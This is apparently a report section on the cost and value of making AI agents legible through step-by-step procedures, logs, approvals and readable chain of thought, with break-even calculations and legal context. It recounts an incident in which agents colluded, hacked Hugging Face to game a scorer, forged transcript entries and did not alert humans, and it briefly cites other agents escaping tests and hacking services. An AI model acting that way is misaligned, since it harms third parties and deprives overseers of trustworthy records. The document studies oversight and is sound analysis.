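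Reviewing an agent's actions afterwards can't undo an email it has sent to a customer. In a sample of nearly a million tool calls by agents built on Anthropic's models, Anthropic estimated that 0.8% were irreversible. At that rate, an agent making forty tool calls an hour would do something irreversible about every three hours.

In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 42.1% of respondents said they sometimes cut short or skipped reading an agent's reasoning because of time, fatigue or too much information. One developer with a three-hour deadline described reading nothing, testing the program and shipping it. Even so, 57.9% wanted lasting records or audit logs.

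Users seem to pay more attention to plans than to single actions. Anthropic reports that they reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents for approval and 3% of single actions. Users probably rejected some of those plans because they preferred another approach, not because they caught an error. Approving a plan also replaces many small decisions with one, but it limits the agent's later actions only if the harness enforces the plan, as CaMeL's interpreter does.

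## What sets the cost, and when it is worth paying

The eight cases measure the legibility cost in points of accuracy, computation, labour and time, so the table gives a unit for each.

| Case | What people can read | Measured cost | Unit | What it gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office procedures released one step at a time | Order of actions | 2.5 to 4.7 for the three stronger models, no clear loss for the smallest | Points of raw accuracy | Models followed the procedure in 95–99% of runs |
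| Search rules for machine-learning agents | Order of attempts | 6.6 to 11.9, partly because the free agent had extra tools | Points of medal rate | Perhaps runs that are easier to follow, which nobody tested |
| Plans fixed before the agent reads data (CaMeL) | The whole plan | About 40 | Points of tasks completed | No successful attacks in the same test |
| Rewards for steps in mathematics | Each line of a solution | No loss of accuracy, but 800,000 labels in the largest experiment | Human labour | Reasoning errors fell from about 20% to 11% in an earlier experiment |
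| Solutions written for a weaker checker | The finished solution | About 20 | Points of accuracy | People judged the solutions about as well as before training |
| Chain of thought kept out of the reward | Reasoning text | Some genuine solutions forgone, with no overall figure | Capability | A monitor caught 95% of two common cheats, against 60% from actions alone |
| Limits on looping | Reasoning that would otherwise stay in internal numbers | 7% to 22% for a developer that avoids looping, unknown for Astra | Extra training computation | Less hidden computation before each word |
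| Human approval of single actions | Each action before it happens | About 10 minutes per hour of agent work, in an example with 40 requests | Human time | Testers refused 13.6% of planted dangerous commands |

These figures measure different kinds of cost, so they can't be ranked directly. A 40-point loss would make most assistants useless, while a large developer can afford 800,000 labels. The comparisons also differ in quality. Schabert and Peters ran a controlled test, but nobody outside OpenAI can make the comparison for Astra.

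### Why some constraints cost more than others

Whether a constraint hurts stronger models more than weaker ones depends on whether it removes work or adds it. When models received office procedures one step at a time, the smallest model benefited most, because small models are bad at keeping their place in a long document and no longer had to. When models had to plan industrial maintenance tasks before reading any data, the weakest model lost most, because small models are also bad at foreseeing what the data might contain.

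A model's general strength is still a poor guide to how well it will follow a particular procedure. GLM 5 is one of the larger models that Schabert and Peters tested, yet its grounded accuracy on patient registration was 48% with the whole procedure in the prompt and 100% with steps. Kimi K2.5 went from 98% to 91% on the same procedure. An organisation would probably learn more from checking how often its model already follows its own procedure than from the model's benchmark scores.

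The structure of the task matters at least as much. Averaged over the four models, step delivery raised grounded accuracy on six of the 12 procedures and lowered it on the other six. It suited procedures that always run in the same order. When classifying dangerous goods, GLM 5 took six different routes if it had the whole text and only one if it received steps. Accuracy fell most on branching procedures.

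Fixed plans caused similar problems when the next step depended on the contents of an email, and *Trident*'s limited replanning recovered about two-thirds of the loss. Designers can therefore avoid much of the loss by letting the agent commit to its steps later.

The performance lost to a constraint on actions is the easiest to measure, because the constraint affects every task and the organisation can switch it off for a sample of them. The loss from a constraint on training is harder to measure, because the right comparison is with a second model that nobody has trained. The table therefore has no overall figure for keeping the chain of thought out of the reward, and none for Astra. The loss from keeping reasoning in words also changes over time. It was small while models had to write out their reasoning to solve hard problems, and it grows as they learn to solve them without doing so.

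Faithfulness affects the benefit of a legible procedure more than it affects performance. Kim and Lee's translator lost only a tenth of a point of accuracy, but its reward didn't require the text to follow the solver's reasoning. An organisation that adopted it would get a readable justification with almost no loss of accuracy, but might learn nothing about how the model decided. A log that the harness writes also has little effect on performance and is better evidence, but it stays faithful only while the agent can't tamper with the harness.

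### A break-even rule

Step delivery made wrong answers more common for the three stronger models and made correct but unchecked answers rarer. Whether that is a good exchange depends on what each kind of answer costs the organisation. Let w be the cost of a wrong answer, and u the cost of a correct answer that the agent reached without the required checks. Suppose the constraint raises the share of wrong answers by ΔW, lowers the share of unchecked ones by ΔU, and adds k to the cost of computation per task. It pays if

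u · ΔU > w · ΔW + k

For Kimi K2.5, the strongest of the four models, wrong answers rose by 3.8 points and unchecked answers fell by 2.1. Ignoring computing costs, an unchecked answer must be at least about 1.8 times as bad as a wrong one (3.8 / 2.1) for the change to be worthwhile. A bank that considers the two equally bad should leave the whole procedure in the prompt.

The rule penalizes only unchecked answers that were correct. A regulator that requires the checks would object to any run that skipped them, including runs that also got the answer wrong. Kimi skipped the procedure in 5.5% of runs with the whole text and 1.3% with steps, a fall of 4.2 points. If every skipped procedure carries a penalty, added to the penalty for any wrong answer, the constraint is worthwhile once the penalty for skipping reaches about 0.9 times the penalty for a wrong answer (3.8 / 4.2).

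The table applies both versions to the four models, using Schabert and Peters' figures and ignoring computation. "Skipped" means that the model called fewer than half of the expected tools, which is their lenient definition.

| Model | Change in wrong answers (points) | Fall in correct but unchecked answers (points) | Break-even cost of an unchecked answer | Fall in all skipped procedures (points) | Break-even penalty for skipping |
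|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3 8B | −2.3 | 4.2 | None | 18.8 | None |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | +2.5 | 2.9 | 0.9 × wrong | 10.7 | 0.2 × wrong |
| GLM 5 | +4.7 | 1.9 | 2.5 × wrong | 6.9 | 0.7 × wrong |
| Kimi K2.5 | +3.8 | 2.1 | 1.8 × wrong | 4.2 | 0.9 × wrong |

Ministral, the small model, has no break-even point because both kinds of bad answer became rarer. The fall in its wrong answers is within the margin of error, but even at the unfavourable end of the range, where wrong answers rise by 0.7 points, the procedure would break even if an unchecked answer were only a sixth as bad as a wrong one. The figures for the stronger models are uncertain too. Kimi's wrong answers could have risen by anywhere from 1.5 to 6.0 points, which puts its first break-even figure between 0.7 and 2.9.

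The cost of computation changes the result only where errors cost little. Step delivery cost 2.3 cents more per run with Kimi. If a wrong answer costs the bank $50, then over 100 applications the extra errors cost $190 and the extra computation costs $2.30. The constraint pays for itself only if each unchecked answer costs at least about $92. In the office that sorts email, where an error costs five cents, the extra errors cost 19 cents and the extra computation still costs $2.30. An unchecked answer would then have to cost at least about $1.19, or 24 times as much as a wrong one. With Ministral, which added only 0.6 cents per run, it would still have to cost the email office at least about 12 cents.

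The averages also hide differences between procedures. On business verification alone, Kimi gave 17 more wrong answers in 90 cases and 34 fewer unchecked ones, so its break-even ratio is 0.5 instead of 1.8. Ministral does face a trade-off on this procedure, with 11 more wrong answers and 19 fewer unchecked ones, a ratio of about 0.6. DeepSeek's ratio is 1.1. The bank should therefore work out the rule for its own procedure.

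### What the rule leaves out

The most important omission is rare disasters. Schabert and Peters ran each model on about 1,880 cases in each arrangement. If a kind of disaster never happened in 1,880 runs, its true rate could still be as high as about one in 630, since the statistical upper limit is roughly three divided by the number of trials.

Suppose the bank would lose $10 million by opening an account for a company under sanctions, and step delivery cuts the chance of this from one in 100,000 applications to one in 200,000 (invented figures). Step delivery would then save an average of $50 per application. With Kimi, the extra errors and computation cost $1.92 per application, so step delivery would be worth the cost, although no test of this size could detect the reduction in risk.

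Step delivery could also make a disaster more likely, because it leaves the agent less able to correct a faulty procedure. If the bank's procedure names an outdated sanctions list, the agent will consult that list on every run. The error is easier to find in the records, but it affects every application until someone checks them.

The rule also leaves out the records' value for repairing procedures, which favors the constraint, and the effort of reading them, which counts against it. It compares the constraint only with having none, although one that reduces performance less, such as blocking a decision until the log contains a sanctions search, might achieve the same result.

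Control protocols are methods for using a model that may be working against its developers. Research on them measures a similar tradeoff between lost usefulness and added safety.

### What investigators learned from readable reasoning

Most evidence about the value of legibility after something has gone wrong comes from one case. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is an account by three outside researchers who spent a total of six days at OpenAI. Two were from METR, which evaluates AI models, and one was from Redwood Research. About 1,200 agents that should have been working in isolation had found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

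The investigators relied mainly on more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had left for one another, and about 1,300 transcripts containing each agent's actions and raw chain of thought. They used the chains of thought mainly to establish motives. According to this reasoning, most agents wanted to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it. An agent that breaks into a company holding test data would seem to be stealing answers if the investigators saw only its actions. In a sample of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, an AI classifier detected interest in the scorer in 97. It labeled that interest as the main motive for about 60, and finding solutions or other agents' transcripts as the main motive for about 30, though METR had no time to check the labels in detail.

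The difference affects how a developer would try to prevent a repeat. A developer who believed that the agents wanted the answers would block access to them. The reasoning shows that many agents had concluded that their task was impossible and had begun looking for a way around it, which suggests other fixes. The test's creators estimate that about 30–40% of its target programs can't be exploited in the intended way.

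Chains of thought also helped the investigators judge what the agents knew. Many agents had written that the attack was outside their task, and one continued, reasoning that its task was impossible and its peers were taking part. A search of all the transcripts found that at most six agents considered alerting a person, and none tried. A record of commands would show that no agent alerted a person, but not whether any had considered it.

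The agents were able to tamper with the records of their actions. They wrongly believed that the scorer would read their transcripts to see how they reached the answer, so they developed ways to make one command appear in the transcript while another ran. METR found false entries in at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total. Those it found were small, obvious tests, and the preparations for them were visible in the same transcripts. Even so, how far a log can be trusted depends on how well the software that writes it is isolated from the agent. For the bank, that means keeping the log on a machine the agent can't reach.

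The agents did little to disguise their reasoning, although a scorer with the full transcript could have read that too. METR doesn't know why, but it offers one possible explanation: OpenAI tries not to train on the chain of thought, so the agents may have learned to act as if no one grades it. If so, by giving up some performance to leave the reasoning alone, OpenAI helped preserve some of the investigation's best evidence. The agents may instead have taken the idea from a paper describing the test.

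Nobody has measured how much the agents' chain of thought added to METR's reconstruction of the incident. The agents' messages to one another were also readable and revealed many of their plans. To measure the difference, a second team would have to reconstruct the incident from the messages and commands alone and compare its conclusions with METR's.

Reading the record was expensive as well. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so the investigators delegated most of the reading to AI agents. This used roughly $400,000 of computing credits, or about $300 per transcript, which OpenAI provided free. The AI readers missed data, made errors that went unnoticed for some time, and often adopted the point of view of the agent they were reading about. Greenblatt, who did most of the transcript analysis, wrote that the team learned about the falsified commands only on its third visit. He thinks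 incidents are becoming harder to understand faster than AI tools are improving at explaining them, and he lists reasoning in natural language among the advantages that may not last.

The attack went on for days even though the agents were writing their intentions down in readable reasoning. In *Policy Options for Preserving Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Delaney, Guest and Araujo describe how someone could read a worrying intention in the chain of thought and intervene before the model acts on it, which didn't happen here. They expect this benefit to become more important as companies use AI in higher-stakes settings. METR's investigation didn't cover the safeguards. OpenAI examined why they had failed, and according to its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, the outside assessment informed its own analysis.

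### What the law requires

Some organisations can't decide for themselves whether a record justifies the loss in performance. The EU's AI Act sets two relevant requirements for systems it classes as high-risk. Article 12 requires these systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, so that people can trace risks and monitor how the systems operate. Article 14 requires them to be designed so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Those people must be able to understand a system's limits, override its output and stop it, and they must stay aware of the tendency to trust a machine too much.

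The Act originally set these duties to start on 2 August 2026 for uses such as credit scoring and hiring, and on 2 August 2027 for AI built into regulated products. In May 2026, negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, respectively.

An agent that assesses individuals for loans would fall under these rules. The bank's agent for verifying companies probably would not, though anti-money-laundering laws may require the checks anyway.

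Neither article prescribes a fixed workflow or a readable chain of thought. A harness that logs each tool call with its inputs and results would meet much of Article 12 with almost no loss of accuracy. Article 14 could be more expensive to meet, depending on what counts as effective. An approval button nominally provides human control, but most testers in Anthropic's experiment approved a dangerous command. A bank that wanted real oversight might have to ask people for fewer decisions and prepare each one better, for example by paying senior staff to review doubtful matches.

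Some US states require developers to report safety incidents. LaRoche (2026), in *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws*, points out that these laws don't specify what investigation must follow or what evidence the developer must keep. So a developer could report an incident on time but have no transcripts left to examine.

In a November 2026 article in the legal publication Lawfare, Winter and Cullen O'Keefe argue that AI that people can't monitor undermines accountability. The article starts from the Hugging Face attack and a series of similar incidents. OpenAI's agents had attacked the software service RubyGems in May, Anthropic's agents had run commands on outside servers and sent a false tip to a real police department, and Google's Gemini had broken out of a test environment and hacked several companies.

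The July investigation supports the argument. To hold a company responsible for its agents' actions, a court or regulator has to establish what the agents did, and may also want to know whether the company could have foreseen it. Commands and network records can show much of what the agents did. Whether the company could have foreseen it is harder to judge without a record of the agents' reasoning. A developer whose models had been writing about cheating for months had a warning, but if the models wrote nothing, the developer could say it had none. A company might therefore face less liability with a less legible model, unless the law treats the missing record as a fault in itself.

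### Who pays and who can read the record

The company that builds or runs an agent bears the burden of making it legible, while outsiders get part of the benefit. Hugging Face, for example, had an interest in whether anyone could reconstruct what OpenAI's agents had done, but it had no say in how OpenAI trained them.

Companies also benefit from making their own agents legible. The bank can repair its procedures from the records, and OpenAI reduced cheating in training by reading how its models cheated and fixing the faults they exploited. Companies will provide that much legibility without any law. They will probably provide less than outsiders would want, because they don't bear the outsiders' losses and because a rival that provides less can charge less or release a stronger model. *Astra is hard to monitor* warns of a race to the bottom for this reason, and the proposals for a shared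 limit on unwritten reasoning are meant to prevent one.

This pressure is weaker for records of actions than for reasoning. The bank controls its harness, so it can decide what to log and show the logs to its regulator. If the regulator requires the same checks of every bank, none gains an advantage by skipping them. The bank has much less control over the model's reasoning when it buys a closed model from a vendor that shows only summaries. It can't tell whether a summary reflects the reasoning, and it can't compare two vendors on how readable their models' reasoning is. So it has little reason to pay extra for the more legible model, and the vendor is unlikely to recover the cost by charging more.

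If every customer could see the raw reasoning, the vendor would have a motive to train it to look acceptable, and competitors could train their own models on it. Privacy is another problem. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) notes that monitoring individual queries directly affects users' privacy, while monitoring a training run does not.

In the July investigation, OpenAI gave a small group of investigators raw transcripts that the public could not read, and twice invited them back to examine more data. It also set the dates the investigation covered and had the right to remove non-public information from the published report. The investigators' private report to OpenAI quoted more than 100 passages of raw reasoning. OpenAI limited the public version to thirty, and METR paraphrased some of the others.

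METR says that OpenAI removed nothing important to the report's conclusions, except where the report notes otherwise. METR took no payment, but it acknowledges that the need to keep companies willing to invite investigators affected some of its drafting and redaction decisions. An investigator with a legal right of access would not have to take that need into account.

Voluntary access also depends on the company's cooperation, which may be hardest to get after the worst incidents. Ansari reviews twenty ways to govern AI systems while they are in use, including monitoring the chain of thought. Commercial technology already exists for fifteen of them, but Ansari finds that they are ready to use only if the company running the model cooperates.

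Taylor and colleagues recommend that developers report changes in the properties that oversight depends on, preserve the means of oversight when they design new systems, and invest in other techniques in case current ones stop working. Legislators could add a duty to keep transcripts for a fixed period and open them to an authorised investigator after a serious incident. That would require storage, security and privacy rules, but no change to the model, so it wouldn't reduce accuracy. Investigators would still see only the reasoning the model had written down.
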